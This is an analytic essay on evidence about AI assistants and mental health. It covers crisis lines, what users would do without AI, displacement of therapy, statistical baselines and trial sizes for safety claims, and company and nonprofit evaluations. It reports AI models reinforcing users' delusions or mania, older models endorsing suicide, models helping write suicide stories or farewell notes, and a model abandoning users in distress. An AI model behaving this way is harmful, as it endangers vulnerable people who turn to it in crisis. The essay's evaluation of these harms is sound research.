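National averages hide large differences between states and over time. In Alabama, the share of calls answered within the state rose from 68% in July 2022 to 93% in June 2026, while the average wait fell from 46 seconds to 17, according to the state's Department of Mental Health. In Georgia, the in-state share fell from over 80% to 62% in April 2025 and was back to 79% by December, according to Healthbeat's *When suicidal calls come in, who answers?* (2026). A counsellor in another state can still listen, but probably knows less about treatment near the caller.

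An AI assistant answers almost everyone immediately, so it would easily beat crisis lines on answer rates, but those rates don't measure whether the conversation helps.

### Do crisis lines prevent suicides?

A trial that answered one suicidal caller and left the next one ringing would be unethical. Most lines are also anonymous, which makes it hard to learn what happened to callers. And suicide is rare enough, even among callers, that a trial would have to be enormous. Suppose that 100 in 100,000 callers would die by suicide within a year without the line, and that the line would prevent a quarter of those deaths. With p1 = 0.001 and p2 = 0.00075, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires:

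n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p1 − p2)² ≈ 219,000

Only two of the 33 studies that Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed were randomised trials. One was the trial of ASIST, and the other compared programmes for the families and friends of suicidal men. Neither compared a crisis line with no crisis line.

In Hong Kong, older people who had used a helpline died by suicide 2.6 times as often as older people in general. This is probably because people at high risk are more likely to call, so comparing callers with everyone else doesn't show whether the helpline helped. Comparing people who discuss suicide with an AI to everyone else has the same problem.

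Researchers can instead look at deaths in a whole population before and after a service changes. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes a study in JAMA by Patel, Liu and Jena, who used monthly deaths since 1999 to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide without 988. They projected 39,901 deaths from July 2022 to December 2024, but 35,529 occurred, 11% fewer (8.7% to 13.1%).

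Anything else that changed around July 2022 could also explain the gap. The US suicide rate rose by 30% between 2002 and 2022, and a model that extends such a rise will appear to show lives saved whenever the rise stops. Patel and colleagues therefore ran several checks. The shortfall was smaller among people over 65 (4.5%), who use 988 less. Deaths from cancer didn't change, and suicides didn't fall in the same way among young people in England, which had no similar launch.

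They also compared states. Where answered calls grew most (by 146%), suicides among young people were 18.2% below the projection. Where calls grew least (by 24%), they were 10.6% below. This suggests a dose-response relationship, but a straight line through those two points implies a shortfall of about 9% in a state where calls didn't grow at all. If so, most of the national shortfall has little to do with the growth in calls. Two points are far too few for a firm estimate, and 988 may have helped in ways that call numbers don't measure, such as through better-funded centres.

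Patel told the Associated Press that the investment in 988 has "translated into measurable reductions" in deaths (Shastri, 2026, *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*). The study's design doesn't support a claim that strong, and the paper's own wording is more cautious. KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports that suicides at all ages rose by nearly 250 in 2025 while contacts with 988 kept growing. Neither the earlier fall in deaths nor this one small rise is enough to show whether 988 works. The line probably prevents some deaths, but the number is very uncertain.

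### Is the more compassionate reply the better one?

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared AI replies with human ones in four experiments with 556 participants. In one experiment, the human replies came from expert crisis responders. Participants preferred the AI's replies and rated them as more compassionate, and this overall pattern held even when they knew which replies came from an AI.

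These ratings are evidence that AI can write compassionately. But participants judged single replies to other people's descriptions of good and bad experiences, and a crisis responder can't assess danger or keep someone talking in a single reply.

The ASIST trial gives a better reason to doubt compassion ratings. SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014) reports that trained counsellors showed no more empathy than the others, yet their callers improved more. The trained counsellors kept callers on the phone longer and explored their reasons for living, their mixed feelings about dying, and which friends or relatives could help. A compassion rating would have missed these differences. Compassion still matters, since Mishara and colleagues found that callers did better when responders showed empathy and respect. But most counsellors may already show enough of it, and their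 results may differ because of what they do next.

### Is giving the number a pass?

Many people who could use a crisis line don't. *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988. A 2023 survey cited in *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* found that 47% of adults in serious distress had heard of 988 and 6% had used it for themselves. The number is useful to someone who has never heard of it, but about three-quarters of Americans now have, so lack of awareness is becoming a less important reason for not calling. Some people don't call because they are ashamed, and others because they fear being hospitalized against their will.

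Crisis lines also make referrals, and research on what their callers do next gives some idea of how many people use a number they are given. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012) interviewed 654 callers about two weeks after a counsellor referred them elsewhere. Hoffberg and colleagues summarise a similar study of 13,444 callers to the US veterans' crisis line, which can refer people within the veterans' health system.

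| Referral | Followed up |
|---|---|
| Lifeline, to a mental health service new to the caller | 15.8% |
| Lifeline, to the caller's current or earlier provider | 66.7% |
| Veterans' line, callers new to veterans' health care | 71% within a week |
| Veterans' line, callers who had used that care before | 91% within a week |

Over half of the Lifeline callers who didn't get treatment gave reasons such as believing that the problem wasn't serious or that they could handle it alone. About a third mentioned cost.

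If people used a crisis number as often as callers in Gould's study used a new referral, about 16 in 100 would call and 14 or 15 would get through. The real figure could be higher, because a call is free and needs no appointment, or lower, because everyone in the study had already been willing to call a stranger. Either way, the AI's reply may be the only help many of these people get that night, so a test shouldn't pass a reply merely because it contains the number.

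Continuing the conversation while encouraging the person to call is probably better than a referral alone. In the 2025 interviews, callers who rated their counsellor highly on connection, problem-solving and safety were less likely to have suicidal thoughts afterwards. Whether the counsellor had referred them for treatment made no detectable difference (odds ratio 0.90, interval 0.60 to 1.35). But callers who recovered may remember their counsellor more kindly, and counsellors may have referred the people who were worse off. The evidence also comes from conversations with human counsellors. An AI that keeps talking has more chances to say something dangerous, and it might make a call feel unnecessary.

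In a direct hand-over, the AI would connect the person to a responder, with their agreement, and stay until someone answered. This would remove the step at which most people drop out. The veterans' figures suggest that a close link between services helps, but those callers had their own health system, and the researchers could include only 64% of the eligible referrals. A hand-over can fail if nobody picks up, and people who fear losing control may refuse it. Contact afterwards may also matter. When Lifeline counsellors called suicidal people back, 80% of those interviewed said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves, although that study also relied on callers' own judgement.

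An AI company could test these options by randomly giving users in distress either a referral with continued conversation or an offer to hand them over to a human. Like the ASIST trial, this would compare two kinds of help without refusing anyone. The main outcomes would be how many people reached a human and how many were still suicidal the next day.

Tests of AI replies should score whether the AI gives the correct crisis line number, asks directly about suicide, finds out whether the person has a method at hand, and helps them plan the next few hours. Each test should also last long enough for the simulated user to say that they won't call. Psychologists complained that GPT-4 abandoned users in the replayed peer-counselling sessions, and giving a phone number would have addressed only part of that complaint.

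## What would users do if they had no AI to talk to?

Defenders of AI assistants often compare them with no help at all. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Thomas Hull, a psychologist at the company Slingshot AI, told the regulator's advisers that unmet need is driving people to generative AI. Unmet need is certainly large, but the comparison assumes that the user would otherwise have had no help, which is false for anyone who would have called a sister or kept an appointment with a therapist.

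### How many people go without treatment?

In 2025, 54.6 million US adults had a mental illness and 50.9% of them received treatment, according to SAMHSA (2026), the federal mental health agency. Almost 27 million got none. People who are more ill are more likely to get treatment, but about a third of the 18.2 million adults with a serious mental illness went without it.

Cost is only part of the reason people go without treatment. Among people who felt they needed treatment but didn't get it, 61.4% thought it would cost too much, but 72.9% thought they should have been able to cope on their own. Someone who thinks they should cope on their own may talk to an AI because it doesn't feel like treatment, and they probably wouldn't see a therapist if they had no AI to talk to.

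The gap is wider worldwide. National Elf Service's *Closing the care gap* summarises a study of 21 countries by Vigo and colleagues, in which only 6.9% of mental disorders received effective treatment. Fewer than half of people with a disorder thought they needed treatment, and only about a third of those contacted a service. Most people who went without effective treatment therefore had not contacted a service at all. The interviews took place between 2001 and 2019. "Effective" meant that the treatment met a standard for the disorder, not that the patient got better.

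For people who do ask for help, the alternative to AI may be a long wait for treatment. *Half a million children on mental health waiting lists in England* (2026), a press release from the Royal College of Psychiatrists, reports that 550,610 children and young people were waiting for treatment at the end of November 2025. Of these, 53% had waited more than a year and 30% more than two.

The NHS Alliance's *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026) gives a lower figure for April 2026, 417,996, but it counts only children still waiting for a first contact. They had waited a median of 328 days, up from 280 a year earlier. A typical child doesn't necessarily wait that long, because the median excludes children who got help quickly and left the list. About 220,000 had a first contact in the same three months. A child still waiting has no therapist this month but may have one next year, so "nothing" describes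 the alternative to AI only during the wait.

### What do AI users say they would do instead?

These figures cover people with a mental illness or a referral, whether or not they talk to AI. AI users could have less care than other people, or more. Ueda (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 US adults under 50 in October 2025, of whom 638 used AI for mental health support at least once in a typical week. These users had more experience of professional care than the sample as a whole:

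| Contact with a mental health professional | Weekly AI users | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sees one now | 27% | 22% |
| Saw one in the past | 53% | 48% |
| Never | 20% | 30% |

The largest group of AI users in this survey had seen a professional in the past but no longer did. Presumably some had recovered, and others had given up or run out of money.

In a September 2025 survey, the polling company Verasight asked more directly what people who had used AI for mental health or emotional support would have if they could no longer talk to a chatbot. Its report, *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, gives the answers of 353 people. Of these, 52.6% said they would have a strong network of friends and family, 21.6% said they routinely saw a professional, and 17.5% said they had no one. The other 8.3% said they didn't use AI this way after all.

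By this measure, the alternative to AI is "nothing" for fewer than one user in five. But people who have someone to talk to may still never tell them about, say, their panic attacks. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 24% of UK users turned to AI because they were uncomfortable talking to friends or family, and 24% because of long waits for support. The second figure is the closest these surveys come to counting users on waiting lists, though it may include people who were put off by the wait and never joined a list.

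In another survey, 63.7% of users had also sought help from a human therapist within the past year. *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* (Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey, which recruited 499 US adults through the research platform Prolific in February 2025. All of them had used a large language model and reported an ongoing mental health condition. According to Therapy Meets Numbers, a blog for therapists, the 63.7% refers only to the 243 respondents who had used a language model for mental health support, so it represents about 155 people.

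Those 243 people are not typical AI users. They all reported a diagnosed condition, and a diagnosis usually requires a professional, so nearly all of them had probably had some contact with care already. Of the 243, 87.2% had received therapy at some time. This figure shows that many people with a diagnosis use both AI and therapists, but it's a poor estimate for users in general. It also doesn't show whether they went to a therapist before or after they started using AI.

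All these surveys' figures for what users would otherwise do are unlikely to be precise, since even estimates of how many people use AI for mental health support vary widely. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users. Surveys that verified respondents' identities averaged 19%, while the others averaged about 36%. Fake respondents may explain some of that gap, although the surveys also differed in their questions and in whom they asked.

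### Weighing the alternatives

Users would do different things without the AI, so no single alternative is the right baseline for all of them. The average effect of having the AI is:

net effect = effect of the AI − (p1 × effect of alternative 1 + p2 × effect of alternative 2 + …)

Each p is the share of users who would have chosen that alternative. The effects must all be measured against the same baseline, which here is how people would do with no help.

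The numbers in this example are invented. The AI improves a person's score by 2 points.

| Without the AI, the user would turn to | Benefit of that | Gain from having the AI instead | Share in group A | Share in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | +2 | 60% | 30% |
| A friend | 1 | +1 | 25% | 25% |
| A therapist | 5 | −3 | 10% | 40% |
| A crisis line | 1 | +1 | 5% | 5% |

Group A: 2 − (0.60 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.10 × 5 + 0.05 × 1) = 2 − 0.8 = 1.2

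Group B: 2 − (0.30 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.40 × 5 + 0.05 × 1) = 2 − 2.3 = −0.3

The same AI helps group A and harms group B. If the shares of users who would have turned to friends and crisis lines stay fixed, the AI does more harm than good when more than 34% of its users would otherwise have seen a therapist. Even in group A, where users benefit on average, one in ten is 3 points worse off.

The 2-to-5 ratio between the AI and the therapist is plausible. Against weak controls, the average effect on depression was 0.41 for chatbots (in university students) and 0.95 for psychotherapy. But most of these chatbots were designed for therapy, and we know much less about the effect of general assistants.

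The example assumes that people use the AI instead of the alternative, but many use both. Suppose that three-quarters of the people in group B who would have seen a therapist still see one, and that the AI adds nothing for them. Then only 10% of the group loses 3 points, and the net effect changes from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 0.6. Whether people use AI in place of therapy or alongside it therefore matters at least as much as how many users have a therapist.

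The AI's estimated net effect depends heavily on whether people would use the help they have. Excluding Verasight respondents who said they didn't use AI this way, about 57% would have friends or family, 24% a professional and 19% no one. If everyone who named some help would really turn to it, and the AI replaces that help, the AI's net effect is only 0.25 points with the invented benefits. If only half of them would, it is 1.1 points. Respondents said whom they have, not whom they would call, so we can't tell from the survey which figure is closer.

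### Is "better than nothing" a good argument?

Some users would probably have no one to talk to. A respondent in the survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues described a death in the family and being unable to reach anyone in the middle of the night. The respondent said that talking to a language model got them through to morning. A psychologist would have been better, but saying so doesn't help someone who couldn't reach one that night.

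Some evidence also suggests that software helps people most when they have no other help. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI, 2025) reviewed digital products for depression and anxiety and concluded that they improve symptoms, particularly for people who aren't in therapy. The formula predicts this, because people with a therapist have less to gain. But PHTI assessed commercial mental health products, so its finding doesn't show that ordinary conversations with ChatGPT have the same effect.

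The argument fails for users who would get better help without AI. In Ueda's survey, 511 AI users had seen a mental health professional. Of these, 28.4% said they saw professionals less often since they started using AI, 14.3% said more often, and the rest reported no change. About half of the heavy users said less often.

These answers are weak evidence of displacement. Therapy can end for reasons unrelated to AI, and someone who has lost their therapist may use AI heavily as a result. Among people still in therapy, 25.6% reported an increase and 15.7% a decrease, while among former patients 8.6% reported an increase and 34.8% a decrease. That contrast is partly due to how the groups are defined, since anyone who quit therapy because of AI is now a former patient, and anyone whom AI persuaded to get help is probably a current one. Ueda rules out causal conclusions from the survey.

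West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) reports a Gallup survey that asked more directly about displacement. Of people who had used AI for health advice in the past month, 14% said that what it told them led them not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen, but 84% had still seen a provider. The survey covered all kinds of health topics, and only 24% of these users had asked about mental health or emotions.

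Someone with a mild problem who skips an appointment might recover with the AI's advice and leave the appointment for a person who needs it more. AI can also lead people towards care. A KFF (2026) poll of 1,343 US adults found that 7% had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional mental health care. Of those who had used AI for their mental health in any way, 42% later followed up with a professional. We don't know how many of the other 58% needed a professional, or would have seen one if they hadn't used AI.

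If AI replaced professional care, it would do the most damage to people with severe illness, who have the most to gain from a clinician. They may also find it hard to tell that the AI isn't enough. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026) describes a survey in which about half of the young people using AI were neutral or negative about the support they got, especially those using it in place of professional care. This could mean that AI is a poor substitute, or that people without professional care had worse problems to begin with.

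Some speakers at the FDA meeting wanted AI to augment clinicians, not replace them. That is sensible for people who have a clinician, but AI can't augment care that someone doesn't receive.

#### Could AI reduce the supply of human care?

The formula treats the supply of therapists as fixed. But if chatbots are available, a health service may be under less pressure to hire therapists, and an insurer may offer an app instead of paying for sessions. People who never use AI would then lose out too. In group A, 100 users gain a total of 120 points. If the resulting cuts left 24 other people without a therapist or any other help, and each lost 5 points, their losses would cancel out the whole gain.

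Mental health services could plausibly make cuts because of AI, but this worry remains speculative without evidence that they have done so. Long waiting lists and untreated illness were common well before ChatGPT. Cheap software for mild problems could also free clinicians to treat more serious ones.

Rousmaniere and colleagues go further and compare therapists with bank tellers. The number of tellers in the US rose after cash machines spread, because branches became cheaper to run. The comparison is encouraging but not very close. Banks opened branches because they expected to profit from them, while much mental health care depends on what insurers agree to cover and on public budgets, and a government that saves money on therapy can spend it on something else.

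#### Who gets the AI and who gets the clinician?

Even if AI helps everyone who uses it, poorer people may end up relying on it while richer people continue to see therapists. In the KFF poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. In the Gallup survey, 32% of recent AI health users earning less than $24,000 a year said they had used it because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

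The evidence for a divide by income is mixed. KFF notes that uninsured people tend to be younger, and younger people use AI more anyway. Ueda found no consistent relationship between income and using AI for mental health support, though Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely to use it than white respondents, even after adjusting for income and symptoms.

Denying poorer people an AI doesn't give them a clinician. If the AI helps, withholding it for the sake of equality would leave them worse off and nobody better off. This is a strong argument against banning the AI, but it doesn't justify a government offering AI because it has decided not to pay for clinicians. Unlike a user, a government can create new kinds of help. Zimbabwe's Friendship Bench did this by training lay counsellors. A health ministry with few clinicians should compare AI with training more counsellors, even if most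 patients currently get no help.

### Best proven care or local care?

Medical researchers have argued for decades about a similar choice. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known code of ethics for research on people, says that trials should test a new treatment against the best proven one. It allows weaker controls if no proven treatment exists, or if there are compelling methodological reasons and participants face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm from not getting the best proven treatment.

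The fiercest dispute was about HIV. In 1994, a trial showed that a long course of the drug zidovudine cut transmission from mother to baby by about two-thirds. The course was too expensive and complicated for most poor countries, so researchers tested a shorter one there, giving the control group a placebo. Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen objected in 1997 that babies would get HIV from mothers whom the researchers knew how to treat. Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the US agencies behind some of the trials, replied that these women would ordinarily have received no drug. They argued that a health ministry couldn't learn from a comparison with the long course whether the short one was better than existing care.

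Varmus and Satcher were addressing the causal question, which a placebo comparison did answer more clearly. But Lurie and Wolfe rightly argued that the local standard of care reflected the price of zidovudine, not doubts about whether it worked. If researchers treat whatever care is available as the proper standard, a shortage that governments or companies could fix becomes a reason to offer poor people less.

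The parallel with AI is imperfect because a researcher who runs a trial takes on duties to its participants, while a company whose assistant people use at home isn't withholding a therapist from them. But the dispute does separate two claims that people often confuse. Comparing AI with local care can show that it improves on what people have without showing that they are owed nothing more.

One trial could address both concerns. Everyone would keep the care they already had, half would also get the AI, and a further group would get a proven treatment that the health service could afford, such as sessions with a lay counsellor. People in immediate danger of suicide would need active help whichever group they were in, because leaving them without it would risk irreversible harm.

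### How could researchers measure displacement?

Researchers can use a randomized trial to estimate the net effect without guessing the shares in the formula. They would randomly give some people access to an AI and leave the others free to seek any help except AI. In the control group, some people would turn to friends, therapists or crisis lines, as they naturally would without AI, and some would get no help. The difference in symptoms between the two groups would be the net effect.

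To find out how much of that effect involves displacement, researchers would also need to count appointments, crisis calls and conversations with friends in both groups. If 30% of the control group sees a therapist within six months, a trial would need about 1,250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25% in the AI group. That is more people than most chatbot trials have. The trial should last long enough to catch both delayed and cancelled care. In trials with people on a real waiting list, researchers could also record who leaves the list and why.

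Researchers can randomise access to a new therapy chatbot more easily than access to ChatGPT, which anyone can open on a phone. They can ask the control group not to use it, as they did in the ChatMind trial, but some people will use it anyway.

An encouragement design avoids having to forbid anything. A university could randomly offer half its students a free subscription and a short lesson on using an assistant for emotional support, then compare everyone in the two halves, whether or not they took up the offer. Suppose that 50% of the encouraged students use AI for support and 30% of the others do, while 24% and 25% see a therapist. The effect among students who used AI because of the offer is:

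(24% − 25%) ÷ (50% − 30%) = −5 percentage points

For every 100 students who used AI because of the offer, five fewer saw a therapist. This calculation assumes that the offer affects therapy only by changing AI use, which would be false if the lesson also advertised the counselling service. It also assumes that the offer discourages nobody from using AI. The result doesn't cover students who would have used AI anyway, and they may be the heaviest users. Because only a fifth of the students changed their behaviour, reliably detecting that one-point difference would take about 29,000 students in each half.

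Records of service use make studies of that size more realistic. Researchers could link consenting users' AI use to their insurance claims or health records, which would be more reliable than asking people to remember whether they see a therapist less often. But comparing users before and after they start using AI would be misleading. People tend to look for help of every kind when they feel worse, so therapy visits might rise just as AI use begins, and the AI would appear to have caused the rise. A health service could avoid this problem by introducing a chatbot at different clinics in a random order and comparing clinics that have it with those still waiting.

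Outages of AI assistants offer a natural experiment. If a popular assistant fails for several hours and calls to crisis lines rise, some users were probably relying on it in place of a crisis line. This would show only short-term substitution, since finding a therapist usually takes longer than an outage lasts.

Most of these methods would miss any effect on the supply of care. If a health service hires fewer therapists because AI exists, this affects people with and without access to the AI equally, so the difference between them stays the same. To measure the effect, researchers would have to track staffing, budgets and waiting times for years in health systems that adopt AI at different rates, and those systems might also differ in other ways.

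## Which baseline can support a claim that an AI assistant is safe?

A treatment can help most people and gravely harm a few, and the harm will barely change the average result. Suppose 10,000 people talk to an AI about their depression. All but one improve by 2 points on a 27-point questionnaire, and one dies by suicide after the AI encourages it. Even if researchers gave that person the worst possible score, the average improvement would fall by less than 0.003 points. In a real trial, the death might be recorded only as missing data.

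The average benefit of chatbots in trials, about 0.3 standard deviations for depression, doesn't establish that they are safe. To judge safety, researchers have to count the people who came to harm. That count needs a baseline too, because some people get worse whatever help they receive.

### How many people get worse anyway?

Psychotherapy researchers usually say that someone has deteriorated if their symptoms worsened by more than measurement error would readily explain. *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, a meta-analysis by Cuijpers and colleagues of 38 studies, found deterioration in 6% of young people who had therapy (95% interval 5% to 8%) and 13% of those in control groups (11% to 16%). If 10% of a chatbot's young users with depression got worse, the chatbot would look worse than therapy but better than the control groups.

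The rates depend heavily on the definition. *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy* argues that the true figures are 19% and 36%, because measurement error hides many real declines. The calculation assumes that people's changes follow a bell curve. In units of measurement error, a curve with an average improvement of 2.23 and a standard deviation of 2.70 reproduces the 54% of therapy patients who reliably improved and the 6% who reliably deteriorated. Removing the spread due to error leaves the standard deviation of the real changes:

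√(2.70² − 1²) ≈ 2.51

Zero change is then 2.23 ÷ 2.51, or 0.89, standard deviations from the average, and 19% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

The criticism is fair, but the 19% includes people whose decline was too small for them or a doctor to notice. By either method, about twice as many people got worse in the control groups as in therapy, so the comparison is more trustworthy than the rates.

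*Effectiveness of Open-Ended Psychotherapy Under Clinically Representative Conditions* puts the usual deterioration rate for adults in therapy at 5 to 10%. Only 1 to 3% of the study's patients deteriorated, perhaps because their therapy had no fixed end and could continue until a setback passed.

Outcomes may look worse in ordinary practice. *Could negative outcomes of psychotherapies be contributing to the lack of an overall population effect* describes an evaluation of 86,121 courses of care with private psychologists in Australia. Patients deteriorated in roughly 10 to 20% of them. Milder cases deteriorated most, which is what regression to the mean would produce. The evaluation had no control group, so we can't tell how many of these people would have got worse without a psychologist.

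*Effectiveness of a guided multicomponent internet and mobile gratitude training program* reports a trial of a digital treatment in which depression reliably worsened in 13 of the 100 people who got the programme and 22 of the 98 on the waiting list, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

A treatment may have harmed someone even if its deterioration rate is lower than the control group's. Suppose 13 in 100 people would get worse without therapy. Therapy might prevent seven of those cases and cause none, or prevent nine and cause two new ones. In both cases, a trial would show deterioration rates of 6% with therapy and 13% without it.

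### What does "no serious harm" rule out?

People fear most that a conversation with an AI will contribute to a suicide or a psychotic episode, not that it will worsen a questionnaire score. Trials are bad at detecting such rare events.

As Sohn and colleagues note, a trial of Woebot for people who misused alcohol or drugs reported no serious adverse events related to taking part. How reassuring this is depends on how many people used the chatbot. If each user has a probability p of suffering some harm, the chance that none of n users suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases is the one that would produce none 5% of the time:

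(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If no one in a group of n people is seriously harmed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of serious harm is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If half of the Woebot trial's 180 participants used the chatbot and none of them was seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.3%.

| People who used the chatbot, none of them harmed | Highest rate still compatible |
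|---|---|
| 106 (the Therabot group) | 2.8%, or 1 in 35 |
| 336 (the Kai group) | 0.9%, or 1 in 112 |
| 3,700 (about half of everyone in the 38 depression trials that Sohn and colleagues pooled) | 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,200 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

A harm that affected one user in 1,000 would hurt thousands of people if a product had millions of users, but about nine times out of ten there would be no cases of it in a trial with 106 users.

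The rule also assumes that researchers would have noticed any harm, which is doubtful for the many chatbot trials that reported no safety monitoring. People who drop out shouldn't count towards n unless the researchers found out what happened to them. And if a trial excluded people at risk of suicide, its result doesn't apply to them, however large n is.

### How large would a safety trial have to be?

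A company might want to show that serious harm is not much more common with its AI than with a human therapist. This is a non-inferiority test like the ones for symptoms, but with a rare outcome. If the AI and the therapist are equally safe and p is the rate of harm with either, an 80% chance of passing requires:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

The rates in this table are invented, and each margin would let harm rise by half.

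| Rate of serious harm with a therapist | Margin | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 in 100 | 6,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 in 1,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | 630,000 |

A trial that measures symptoms with a margin of 0.30 standard deviations needs about 175 people per group. Few people would accept a 50% increase in deaths as "not much worse", but narrowing the margin from 50% to 10% would multiply every number in the last column by 25.

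A clinical trial is unlikely to enrol 1.3 million people, but that is only about 0.14% of the more than 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). A company releasing a new model could give it to a random share of users first, then compare them with everyone else. This would show whether the new model is more dangerous than the old one, but not whether either is safer than a therapist. The company would need users' permission to link their accounts to health records, because it wouldn't otherwise know who went to hospital or died.

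Monitoring after release can also include counting warning signs, which are more common than deaths. The FDA's advisers wanted clinicians and patients to have clear ways to report harm. They also wanted evidence before release on false negatives, which are dangerous situations that a program fails to recognise. Finding these requires checking the conversations that the program did not flag.

A failure rate also needs the right denominator. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports on a test by Common Sense Media, a US group that advises families about technology. OpenAI disputed the findings. The false-negative rate can't be calculated from those two figures alone, because it depends on how many of the 450 prompts should have led to an alert, which is probably not all of them.

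### What do companies compare their models with?

AI companies mostly publish tests of their assistants' replies, not counts of people harmed. Bad replies are common enough to measure, but nobody knows how many of them lead to injury or death.

The tests usually appear in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the October 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the August version. The scores are the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules:

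| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The baselines are the previous model and OpenAI's own policy, and an AI did the grading. OpenAI built the first two tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. A new model that was different but no better overall would still do better on those cases, just as people who join a trial at their worst tend to improve. Some of the rise from 27.3% to 92.6% therefore probably comes from how OpenAI chose the cases, though it's hard to believe that all of it does.

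The August model was already in public use when OpenAI wrote the test on which it scored 27.3%. A model can score well at launch and still have a weakness that nobody has thought to test for.

OpenAI also asked clinicians to compare replies from its new model and the older GPT-4o. It reports that they found 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm from the new model, and 39% fewer in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. A 52% fall could be from 40% to 19% or from 2% to about 1%, so readers can't judge how much danger remained without the starting rate. A model that scores 97.6% is following OpenAI's policy closely, but some clinicians may well disapprove of its replies, since they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

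In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI distinguishes these tests from measurements of real use. The tests are close to a worst case and often use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. Measurements of real use can show how common a problem is and whether users' behaviour is changing. But even when the failure rate in real use is low, the few people in most danger may still get terrible replies.

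Later documents use the same kind of baseline. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk situations and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Improving on both at once is an achievement, because a model can easily become safer by refusing more. But the comparison doesn't show whether either model is safe enough.

A new model can also be worse than the last. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that they perform much like earlier models on user wellbeing, but with some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with these by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model on claude.ai. Other companies' products built on the same model may not have those instructions. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and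 Mythos 5* criticises the card for reporting such declines less prominently than its reassuring headline.

Anthropic has described running its suicide and self-harm tests without the system prompt, to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. These tests help find weaknesses, but they can't show whether a new system prompt has fixed them.

A written policy is another common baseline. Anthropic's protocol on suicide risk states that Claude is not intended to provide therapy. A test can show whether Claude follows the protocol, but not what happens to people who use Claude as a therapist anyway.

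#### One test for several companies

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, avoided some of these problems in August 2026 by giving models from different companies the same test. It simulated over 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model versions, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Automated judges scored 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

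The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This is strong evidence of improvement, since every model was tested with the same simulated users. But 36% is still high, and the baseline is again older AI models, so we don't know how a therapist or a friend would have scored.

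The 3 ÷ n rule also applies to "almost never." Each version had about 650 conversations on average, so even a version with no failures could have a true failure rate of nearly 0.5%, or 1 in 217. That upper limit is higher if only some of the conversations were about suicide, or if repeated conversations with the same simulated user tend to go the same way.

Most of the remaining problems came from requests that looked like ordinary tasks, such as writing a story about suicide or a farewell note. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios (*Study*, 2026). Transluce also found that the consumer apps showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer than the versions developers use. This finding covers models in general, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's account of its system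 prompt, but it is a good reason to ask for scores from before and after the change.

### What does the number of suicidal users show?

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society converted the second figure to 560,000 people a week. At 900 million weekly users, the same percentages would give 1.35 million and 630,000 people.

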